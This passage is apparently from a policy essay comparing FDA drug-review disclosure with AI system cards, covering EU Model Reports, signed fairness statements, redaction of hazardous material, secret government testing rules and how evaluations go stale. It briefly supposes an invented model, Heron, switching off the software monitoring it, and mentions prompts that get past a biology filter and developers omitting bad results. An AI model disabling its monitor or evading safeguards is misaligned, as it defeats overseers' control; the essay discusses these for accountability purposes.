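That last proposal is the most useful one for AI, because a regulator that can't publish a document can still write an honest paragraph about its contents.

### A drug review beside a system card

FDA's file on eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how much disagreement an agency can publish. The disease destroys boys' muscles because their bodies make almost none of the protein dystrophin. The manufacturer, Sarepta, had tested the drug on very few patients. In the 12 boys whose muscle samples FDA could use, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks.

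The agency's reviewers opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug center, overruled them. Ellis Unger, an office director under her, appealed, arguing that such a small increase was unlikely to help patients. Robert Califf, then commissioner, deferred to Woodcock, and FDA approved the drug in September 2016. It then published the whole argument, including a memo in which Califf wrote that a misleading journal article about an early trial should probably be retracted.

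OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers a similarly important decision, to launch a model that had met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

| Item | FDA's file on eteplirsen | OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | FDA staff describe and criticize the company's tests | OpenAI describes tests that it chose |
| Unwelcome results | In a small trial, treated boys did not walk significantly farther than those on placebo | The model met the "Critical" threshold |
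| Dissent | Written objections from the reviewers and Unger | No law requires OpenAI to record any |
| Reasons for the decision | Memos from Woodcock and Califf that respond to the objections | OpenAI's own judgment that its protections were enough |
| Remaining doubts | FDA required another trial to find out whether patients benefit | OpenAI decides which doubts to include |

OpenAI does fairly well at reporting unwelcome results. The largest difference from drug review is in how dissent is reported. The eteplirsen file shows that the officials closest to the data thought the drug should not be on the market. If a system card records no disagreement, a reader can't tell whether everyone agreed or the developer left the objections out.

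The file didn't stop FDA from approving a drug on thin evidence, but it let doctors, insurers and parents read Unger's argument and decide for themselves how much to expect from the drug.

Independent measurements suggest that AI developers disclose less than they could. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they publish about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had made the criteria stricter, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This wide range shows that a company can disclose much more than most do and stay in business.

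But the index measures whether a company publishes a given type of information. A developer could earn the point for reporting its risk evaluations while leaving out the worst result. Someone has to compare the summary with the file to detect the omission.

### The EU's Model Report

The European Union has a regulator that receives the file. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security agrees to send a Model Report on each of its most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The report must contain:

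- a description of the model, how the developer trained it, how people use it and how the developer intends it to behave;
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders had any input;
- the results of its risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
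- its safeguards and security measures; and
- any reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

Requiring random samples is useful because an official who reads five of the model's attempts may notice that it kept failing due to a broken tool. A developer could easily leave this out of a table of scores.

The developer must send the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. So the office may start reading after the public has started using the model, whereas the FDA reads the dossier for months before anyone can buy the drug.

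The developer publishes only a summarized version of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The summary has to describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The Code sets no separate deadline for publication, and it exempts models that are at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed.

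The developer writes the summary as well as the report. It could probably meet the requirement with its ordinary system card, in which case Europeans would read the same document as everyone else.

The AI Act lets the Commission enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives developers a good reason to send an accurate Model Report. It gives them less reason to publish a fair summary, because the Code gives officials no part in writing the summary and doesn't require them to tell readers whether it is fair.

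By contrast, the European Medicines Agency publishes its own assessment of each drug, usually including those refused. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, when the agency's committee recommends against a drug, the agency posts a question-and-answer document that Friday and the full documentation two weeks after the final decision. The EU could ask the AI Office to do something similar, though the office would need more staff to write full assessments as fast as developers release models.

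### A signed statement that the summary is fair

An easier remedy would be to let the developer write the summary and have someone who has read the file vouch for it. Financial auditors already do this. They sign an opinion on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture in all material respects, but they don't publish its ledgers.

For a frontier model, the signer could be a regulator or a third-party evaluator. The statement could fit on one page and answer four questions:

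- Which version of the file did the signer read, and which parts could she not see?
- Does the summary account for every test in the developer's log, at least by number and type?
- Did the developer leave out anything that would change a careful reader's view of the risk?
- Does the signer disagree with the developer's conclusion?

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the discussion of change plans, logged 40 tests and described 31 of them in the system card. The signer looks at the other nine. Six are duplicates, and two crashed before producing a result. In the last, Heron switched off the software that was monitoring it. The signer offers to sign without an exception if the developer adds that result to the card. If the developer refuses, she signs with an exception, stating that the card is fair except that it omits a result about how the model behaves under supervision.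 She doesn't have to reveal how the test worked.

The figures from the refusal letters give a rough idea of what this could achieve. Companies failed to mention 13 of FDA's requests for new trials, so when a company mentioned no request, there was still a 31% chance that FDA had made one. If a signer had caught nine out of ten of those omissions, an average of 1.3 would have remained among about 30 cases with no request mentioned, and the chance would have fallen to about 4%.

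The signer confirms only that the summary matches the file. A fair summary of weak tests is still poor evidence of safety. A signer who has seen only part of the file can vouch, at most, for what the summary says about that part.

People will also disagree about what is material, as Karst and Torrente did about the refusal letters. Anthropic's statement about the pace of its research is a good test case. The private estimate differed only slightly from "not doubled", but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A sensible rule would treat an omission as material if it could change a reader's view of whether the developer had crossed a threshold. Under that rule, METR would have signed with an exception.

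A developer might also show its file to three evaluators and publish only the most favorable signed statement. To prevent this, the developer should have to name the signer before testing begins, and the signer should be free to say publicly if she declines to sign. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research already contains part of this, since Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. But that right covers Apollo's own reports, whereas the proposed statement would cover the developer's system card, which many more people are likely to read.

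In Europe, the AI Office would be a natural signer because it already receives the unredacted Model Report and doesn't depend on developers for contracts. In the United States, no public body is entitled to a similar file, so for now the signer would have to be an evaluator that the developer chooses to give access. Developers with good files have some reason to accept a signer, because a signature would distinguish their system cards from those of rivals that left things out.

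### When the government slants or withholds the summary

Governments also have reasons to slant what they publish. An agency may want to defend its approval of a product or exaggerate the danger of one it has restricted. Karst and Torrente suspected that FDA's campaign to publish refusal letters came partly from frustration at having to stay silent while companies criticized it. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that FDA would write its letters differently once it knew they would become public. That could make the letters clearer or blander.

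Governments can also choose not to publish. FDA stopped releasing its letters after one petition, and the Trump administration has not published its framework for testing AI models. Having the government write the summary instead of the developer could leave readers with no summary.

FDA's record suggests a partial solution. A statute requires the agency to publish staff reviews of approved drugs by set deadlines and forbids managers to change a review once it is final. The release of refusal letters, however, depended on a policy championed by Commissioner Marty Makary, who has since left the agency. Before leaving, he asked Congress to write the power to release the letters into law. That would help against lawsuits, but a future commissioner could still choose not to release them. An AI law should therefore require publication by a deadline.

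It also helps to have more than one party publish an account. Investors could see the problem with Corcept's account because they also had FDA's. If developers continue to write system cards and a regulator adds a signed statement, a slanted statement from the regulator can't replace the developer's evidence, and the developer can answer it in public. An independent evaluator could also sign a statement. If she called a card fair and the regulator didn't, readers would at least know that two people who had seen the file disagreed.

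If the regulator hasn't signed the statement within 30 days of receiving the file, the law should also require the developer to say so on the first page of the system card and give the date it sent the file. An official could still stay silent for political reasons, but readers would know who was holding up the statement and for how long.

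## Commercial secrets and hazardous information

The secrets in a drug file are mostly commercial, so a leak would mainly help the sponsor's rivals. A frontier developer's file contains both commercial secrets and information hazards, which are true facts whose release could help someone cause harm.

Suppose the file on Heron, an invented model, describes a training method that cuts computing costs by a third and a series of prompts that reliably gets past Heron's filter for biological questions. If the developer blacks out both passages, a reader can't tell which hides a trade secret and which hides a hazard. A single rule for both would either release the prompts or protect the training method much more than it should.

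### Three grounds for secrecy

A third reason for secrecy is that publishing a test's questions can spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

| Ground | Who gets hurt by release | When the harm ends | Who can judge the redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secret | Mainly the company | When rivals catch up or the product is obsolete | An official or judge who is used to business records |
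| Information hazard | People outside the company | When the developer fixes the weakness; for knowledge of how to make a weapon, perhaps never | Specialists in the field, who have to see the material |
| Spoiled test | Anyone who relies on later results | When somebody writes new questions | Whoever maintains the test |

A company can choose to disclose its own trade secrets, but publishing hazardous information puts other people at risk, and the company can't consent to that risk for them. This makes the developer a poor judge of what is too hazardous to publish, because it bears little of the harm from publishing too much and gains if it can hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

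The risk of spoiling a test is a reason to keep its questions from the developer too, since the developer could train on them, even by accident. This reason for secrecy is therefore strongest for tests that belong to an outside evaluator, and weaker for a developer's private test, because the developer already has the questions.

Some material could be withheld either as a commercial secret or as a hazard. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report could help competitors speed up their research, so it is a commercial secret. Someone who fears a race between AI companies could also call it a hazard. The label matters because a commercial secret can be published after a year or two, while hazardous information may have to stay secret much longer.

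### What each part of an evaluation report gives away

Developers can separate the dangerous parts of an evaluation from the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the design and grading of the test, elicitation, scores, comparisons with people, and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion has a minimum and a higher bar for full credit. A developer may leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement about them.

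Test questions can carry dangerous information even without their answers, because they may point to a problem that a specialist thought worth solving. But if a developer withholds all of them, readers can't tell what the test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether those questions required looking up facts or planning. STREAM's solution is to provide one example question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Its sample still shows that the answer contained four laboratory steps in about 600 words, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test.

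A full account of elicitation would help readers get the most out of a model, and part of it may help them defeat its safeguards. It also has commercial value, since the same techniques can improve the product. Without any account, a reader can't tell whether a model did poorly because it is weak or because the testers made little effort. The developer can usually publish the harmless details, including the tools, number of attempts, computing time and staff hours, and withhold the prompts that got past refusals.

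Transcripts of a model succeeding at a dangerous task are probably the most hazardous part of the file, because they may contain the help that the safeguards are meant to block. Withholding them prevents readers from checking the grading. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, put 542 prompts to 52 models, ten times each. It recorded whether the model supplied the substance of what the prompt requested, but not whether the answer was accurate or usable. Readers who see only the percentages can't tell working instructions from confidently stated errors, so a specialist has to read some of the answers for them.

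Scores might help a wrongdoer choose a model, although he could also try a few himself. SecureBio, an organization that tests models on biology, publishes all its scores on a public dashboard that covers models from nine companies. If biosecurity specialists are willing to publish their scores, a developer that withholds its own as hazardous should explain why.

A score can still mislead if it is reported without the test's answer format, and disclosing the format does not help an attacker. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which the model must find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so nothing was concealed.

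The threshold is the result at which a developer would treat the model as dangerous. Publishing it would barely help an attacker, although another developer could aim to stop just short of it. Without a threshold, a reader doesn't know whether a score of 60% is alarming or reassuring. STREAM includes an invented example in which the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a higher score would only call for more testing.

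An attacker can use a weakness in a safeguard as soon as he reads about it. Readers also need to know about weaknesses, and they have no standard rating to rely on instead. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the lack of an agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work. But without describing the technique, a developer can report how long its testers took to get past a safeguard, how much information they obtained, and whether it has fixed the weakness. Anthropic's success rate for Fable's new classifier, for example, is informative even to someone who has never seen the technique it blocks.

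An evaluation's overall conclusion is the hardest part to justify withholding. A statement that a model gives expert-level help in virology might attract a few people with bad intentions, but it contains no instructions. Before GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, SecureBio tested two versions of it with OpenAI's biological filter switched off. SecureBio then published its finding that the model had outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests.

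### How well developers meet the standard

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 23 criteria if alternatives, such as the separate sets for human and automated graders, are counted only once. At least one report met 16 of these at least partly, and eight fully.

Accounts of individual tests scored worse. The account of one o3 test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while another met 8 of 22. The best account of a Gemini test met 5 of 19. All three companies could therefore improve their reporting a lot by copying each other, without revealing anything that a competitor considered too dangerous to publish.

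None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers may have left out the first two because publishing them could be hazardous, and Reed and colleagues suggest that they may also have withheld elicitation methods for commercial reasons. Neither reason explains the third omission very well, because describing the results that would have changed a conclusion reveals no dangerous technique. The paper's explanation is that developers like to weigh all the evidence together, and it is difficult to write down in advance how they will do that.

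All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't trying to meet it. The three people who scored the reports had all helped write the standard, but they sent their judgments to the companies for comment and acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of the judgments. Nobody appears to have published a similar scoring of 2026 reports, so it isn't clear how much developers have improved. STREAM also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test.

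### Redactions under California law

Section 22757.12(f) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a developer to make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction."

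So a developer has to say what it redacted and why, with something like "two paragraphs on elicitation, removed to protect public safety." But the developer decides which redactions are necessary, and no provision requires anyone else to routinely read the full text. The attorney general could argue that a badly redacted document doesn't comply with the law, but would first need some reason to suspect it. Andrea Martinez writes in a post for the *American University Business Law Review* that it is uncertain which justifications will suffice and how much a developer may redact.

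The law leaves a larger gap by requiring only summaries of risk assessments. A developer that omits a worrying test from its summary has not redacted anything, so the labelling rule does not apply and the developer does not have to explain the omission. The ban on materially misleading statements limits such omissions, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

California could check redactions through a confidential channel it already has. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. Legislators could have developers send redacted passages the same way, though the office would need to hire people who understand the material.

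### When a hazard claim hides another motive

A hazard claim is convenient for anyone who wants to withhold a document. Citing public safety makes a company sound responsible, whereas claiming a trade secret admits that it is protecting its profits. Few critics also want to demand the release of something that could turn out to help a terrorist.

Governments do stretch secrecy rules. The Federation of American Scientists described a case in which Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the Central Intelligence Agency had used a law protecting information about its organization and staff, including names and salaries, to withhold records the law didn't cover. One ruling doesn't show how often this happens. There is more suspicion than evidence that AI developers do the same, partly because proving it would require reading what they had blacked out.

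Developers and officials can fairly reply that outsiders usually can't judge whether a single passage is hazardous without seeing it. Even then, a layperson can't tell whether a laboratory detail is standard textbook material or the step that amateurs get wrong. This is a reason to have a specialist review the passage rather than withhold it from everyone. Outsiders can also judge many claims from the type of material involved. Howell, for example, had to decide what kinds of records a statute covered, which didn't require intelligence expertise. Similarly, a reader could reasonably reject a developer's claim that the number of questions in its test was an information hazard.

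Labelled redactions make this sort of judgment possible. Freedom-of-information law has a well-tested version called a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case. The agency lists each record it is withholding and gives its grounds. Protect Democracy, a group that is suing the government over its AI testing framework, asked for more detail in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). For each partly withheld document, it wanted to know what proportion was withheld and how the withheld material was spread through the text.

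An AI developer's label could give the reason for withholding a passage, the passage's length, the name of any outsider who has read it, and a date for reconsidering the decision. The developer should have to choose one main reason, so that it can't describe a commercial secret as a hazard without making a false statement. But attackers would learn from a label such as "One prompt that defeats the filter in five minutes" that an easy route exists, so some labels will have to be vague.

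A label is the developer's unverified claim, but a cleared reviewer can check it by reading the full text. The reviewer needs the right expertise and, if necessary, a security clearance. If Heron's report has 40 redactions, for example, the reviewer might check eight at random.

| Unjustified redactions among the 40 | Chance that the reviewer finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 92% |
| 2 | 36% |

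Spot checks would probably catch a developer that overuses redactions but would usually miss one that hides a couple of very bad results. The reviewer should therefore read the full text behind every redaction that bears on the overall conclusion and spot-check the others.

Reviewers also need to be free to speak. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation but kept control of its methods. SecureBio also reserves the right to publish its reports independently of developers. A reviewer who reads classified material has less freedom, because the government that cleared her can forbid her to explain an objection. The terms should at least let her say publicly that the stated reason for a redaction doesn't justify it.

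Delayed release works when information is dangerous to publish only for a limited time. A developer can publish a weakness in Heron's filter after fixing it, and a fixed deadline for publication would discourage the developer from leaving it unfixed. If Heron's weights were public, the developer couldn't fix the copies already in circulation, so waiting would achieve much less. A method for making a weapon may be just as dangerous to publish in ten years.

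Delay is also worse for readers than it is with drugs, because details published six months late may describe a model that few people still use. The conclusion should be published when the model is released, even if some of the evidence has to come later.

### Secret results and secret rules

The government's benchmark for hacking ability is classified. Under Executive Order 14409, officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

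Much of this secrecy is defensible. The tests may use unpatched security holes or reveal what the National Security Agency knows about breaking into computers. A list of scores could help a foreign intelligence service decide which model to steal, and publishing the tasks would spoil them as tests. But because of the secrecy, almost nobody outside the government can check the results.

The rules of review, by contrast, can be published. They determine which models the government wants to see, what a developer must submit, who decides and what happens afterward. Knowing that a review lasts 30 days, for example, would not help an attacker break into a system. FDA publishes its equivalent rules in the Code of Federal Regulations.

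The administration has nevertheless also kept its own rules secret. When it finished the voluntary framework in August 2026, an official gave no details but confirmed that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). In October, Conner listed another open question: whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer presumably matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

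Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the Vaughn index that came with the government's October 30 letter. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full.

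| Record | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

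Agencies often claim several grounds for withholding records at once, which the law allows, but a reader of this index can't tell which ground the government is relying on. The ground for deliberations protects candid advice among officials, whether or not its release would endanger anybody. Courts have generally refused to let agencies use it to hide rules they have adopted, although the related privilege for a president's communications is broader. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the claims in this case.

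Whether to release the messages to companies is harder to decide. The government says that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, and spies would want to know which companies have early access to a powerful hacking tool. But the public also has an interest in the names, because they would show whether the government favors its friends. As a sensible compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital network or bank could then see whether it qualified, and the government could keep the list confidential.

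Withholding the framework is harder to defend. The government said it could not separate out and release any part of the records. The seven pages may include the classified threshold, but officials could black out a number. The sentences on procedure are probably not all dangerous, especially since the outline was already public in the executive order.

Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the public can't simply trust this administration to act in good faith, given its record of rewarding some companies and retaliating against others. He writes for Protect Democracy, which is suing the government, so he is hardly neutral. But under any president, outsiders who can't read the criteria can't check whether two similar models got similar treatment.

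The best argument for secret rules is that developers would game public ones, for example by building a model that scores just under the threshold. This is a good reason to hide the test tasks and perhaps the exact passing score, but not the whole framework, because the developers most able to game the rules have to know them to take part. The Internal Revenue Service similarly keeps its formula for choosing which tax returns to audit secret, while anyone can read the tax code. OpenAI has published a written description of its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability without publishing the tests, and the government could do the same.

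## How long an evaluation stays valid

Late publication does less harm in medicine, because a good trial's results usually hold for decades. In 1988, a trial called ISIS-2 reported on about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Those who took aspirin for a month were about 23% less likely to die of vascular causes within five weeks, and doctors still give aspirin to heart attack patients. The molecule is the same as in 1988, human bodies have hardly changed, and a patient needs no special skill to get the effect.

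A frontier model's weights can stay the same too, but a test result also depends on the testers' skill and budget, whether the questions are still secret, how hard the test is, and what other tools people have. All of these can change within months.

### Better elicitation and tools

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. That summer, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) described new agent software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan moves. With this software and the same weights, Sol scored 95.35%. Some of the gain came from second attempts, because the researchers used a higher reasoning effort to rerun any game on which Sol had scored below 80, and kept the better score. Even so, a report that Sol couldn't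 handle such games would have been out of date almost immediately.

Better elicitation mainly puts negative findings in doubt. If a model failed to break into a test network, the tester has learned only that the methods of the day didn't work, whereas a successful break-in shows that the model had the ability, whatever is discovered later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability.

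An evaluation's conclusion can change even before the model is released. OpenAI first thought that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By September 1, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, it had decided that Astra did reach it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

### Leaked test questions

Published test questions often end up in training data. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, can solve 40% of a test's questions without having seen them. A quarter of the questions then leak into its training data, and it gets all of those right. Its score is now 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 55%.

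The extra 15 points could cause a false alarm on a test of dangerous ability. The same kind of leak is worse on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it would make the model look safer than it is.

Keeping the questions private may not be enough to keep an evaluation valid. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that those with private questions stopped separating the best models about as often as public ones did. Only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence. But developers could plausibly get better at a familiar type of question without seeing the actual ones.

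Leaks can also distort scores without changing rankings much. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used thousands of benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices were falling after adjusting for quality. Removing the benchmarks suspected of leaks barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated price trend by a factor of about 1.6 a year because the gaps between the models' scores changed. A regulator checking whether a model has passed 60% would therefore need to account for leaks, even if a customer choosing the best model could ignore them.

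### Scores at the top of the scale

A puzzle test can have little room left to measure improvement within two years of its release. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series, stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

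ARC-AGI-3 is saturating even faster. Frontier models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November. The designers expected to need replacements. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the gap between AI and human ability "a moving target."

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are close to the highest anyone has achieved and too close together to tell apart. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The closer the index is to 1, the less useful the benchmark is for judging which of the top models is better.

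For a test with 400 questions, the researchers use the square root, 20, as the effective size so that the largest tests don't dominate the results. If the first model scores 96% and the fifth 93%, the gap is 3 points and its standard error is about 7 points. R is then about 0.42 and the index is 0.84. If the scores were 60% and 30%, the index would be 0.02. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

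A test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only while the model fails it. Even a sound test stops being useful for this once models master the task and saturate it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and now took more subjective judgment than it would like.

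### Changes outside the model

A file on Heron can stay accurate while the world around Heron changes. Suppose testers get Heron to break into a network for $10,000 and conclude that the attack costs too much for most small-time criminals.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, from the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls faster just after a model first reaches that score, then more slowly. Zhu's estimates are much lower.

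| Estimate | What $10,000 of work would cost a year later |
|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average (13-fold) | $770 |
| Roodman and Bye, for a newly reached score (75-fold) | $130 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later (4.7-fold) | $2,130 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality (about 2-fold) | $4,820 |
| Zhu, per completed task (no fall) | $10,000 |

The last row differs because newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and the extra text cancels the fall in the price per word. That row may be closer to what an attacker pays, since he pays for the completed job. But Roodman and Bye also included the reasoning, because they measured the cost of answering actual test questions. Their tests covered mathematics, science and games, and hacking may not follow the same trend.

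Zhu also found that the price of any one model falls by only about 10% a year. Most of the savings come from switching to newer models. Heron may therefore remain expensive to misuse while another company's model makes the same attack affordable, and a regulator who watches only Heron would miss this.

Cheaper attempts also make rare successes easier to find. At a thirteenth of the price, a budget that once paid for 100 attempts pays for 1,300. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of seeing at least one success rises from about 10% to 73%.

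Open models also spread abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But an old evaluation sometimes overstates the danger, for example when software companies have since fixed the security holes that a model could exploit.

### An FDA review beside Anthropic's releases

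Under its current agreement with the drug industry, FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new molecule within ten months of the 60-day filing check, much longer than the 180-day cycle in its regulations. In the timeline below, Anthropic hypothetically sends Claude Opus 4 to a regulator working to FDA's current target on the day the company actually released the model.

| Day | Date | Event |
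|---|---|---|
| 0 | May 22, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, and the imaginary review begins |
| 30 | June 21, 2025 | An access window as long as the current US one would close |
| 60 | July 21, 2025 | The regulator would accept the file for review |
| 180 | November 18, 2025 | The cycle in FDA's regulations would end |
| 186 | November 24, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 259 | February 5, 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
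| 364 | May 21, 2026 | The regulator would reach its target date for a decision |
| 383 | June 9, 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 536 | November 9, 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |

The releases in the table are 186, 73, 124 and 153 days apart. The actual gaps between releases were shorter, because the table leaves out models such as Opus 4.1, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. By the time the regulator ruled on Opus 4, most customers would have had little reason to use it.

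The 30-day American window fits easily between releases. It leaves time for automated tests and some attacks on the safeguards, but hardly enough to recruit people for an uplift study, run it and analyze the results.

Developers can slow down if they choose. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Even without an extension, the delay is longer than the government's window.

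### Drugs whose evidence ages

Influenza viruses keep mutating, so last winter's vaccine may protect poorly against this winter's strains. Experts convened by the World Health Organization recommend strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere, and FDA chooses the strains for the United States. A manufacturer with a licensed vaccine then files a supplement for the new strains and doesn't have to repeat its large trials. Most American doses expire at the end of June, after the season ends.

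FDA can renew the vaccine this quickly because the manufacturer keeps the same process and changes only the strains. An AI regulator could similarly approve a testing procedure once and require fresh questions and attack methods on a fixed date. But it would have less reason to trust the procedure, because nobody has decades of experience with how changing the contents of such tests affects their results.

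Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic even though the drug stays the same. Doctors once cured gonorrhea with a single dose of ciprofloxacin. The original trial results were accurate for the bacteria of the time, but resistance spread, and in 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending that whole class of drugs for the disease.

Laboratories decide whether a patient's infection is resistant to a drug by using a breakpoint, a cutoff based on how much of the drug it takes to stop the bacteria growing. Breakpoints also go out of date. Under a 2016 law, FDA reviews new standards for them at least every six months and posts the current ones online. Drug labels refer doctors to that website, so FDA doesn't need to rewrite every label when a breakpoint changes.

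This would suit frontier AI well. A regulator could keep one public list of current attack costs and open models' existing abilities, and every model's file could refer to it. When the cost of a type of attack fell, the regulator could update the list and look for conclusions that depended on the old figure.

### Expiry dates, triggers and margins

An expiry date sets how long readers may rely on a conclusion, and different conclusions in the same file need different dates. The finding that Heron broke into the test network can remain valid until the model's weights change, while a finding that it failed to break in might expire after three months. Evaluators need to recalculate an estimate that the attack costs $10,000 whenever a much cheaper model appears.

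Among current policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has something close to this. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks in certain areas. Each report describes the situation on a stated date, no more than 30 days before publication. But if the next report is late, the old conclusions don't lapse under the policy, and the company doesn't have to take any model off the market.

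Under European drug law, a new medicine normally gets a five-year authorization, which the company has to renew once. If regulators approve a medicine on incomplete evidence, the authorization lasts only one year at a time. Frontier AI evaluations have more in common with approvals based on incomplete evidence.

A trigger is an event that prompts retesting regardless of the schedule. Anthropic promises a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. It also promises one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. OpenAI records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. These conditions could serve as triggers if OpenAI published them in specific terms and someone outside the company watched for them.

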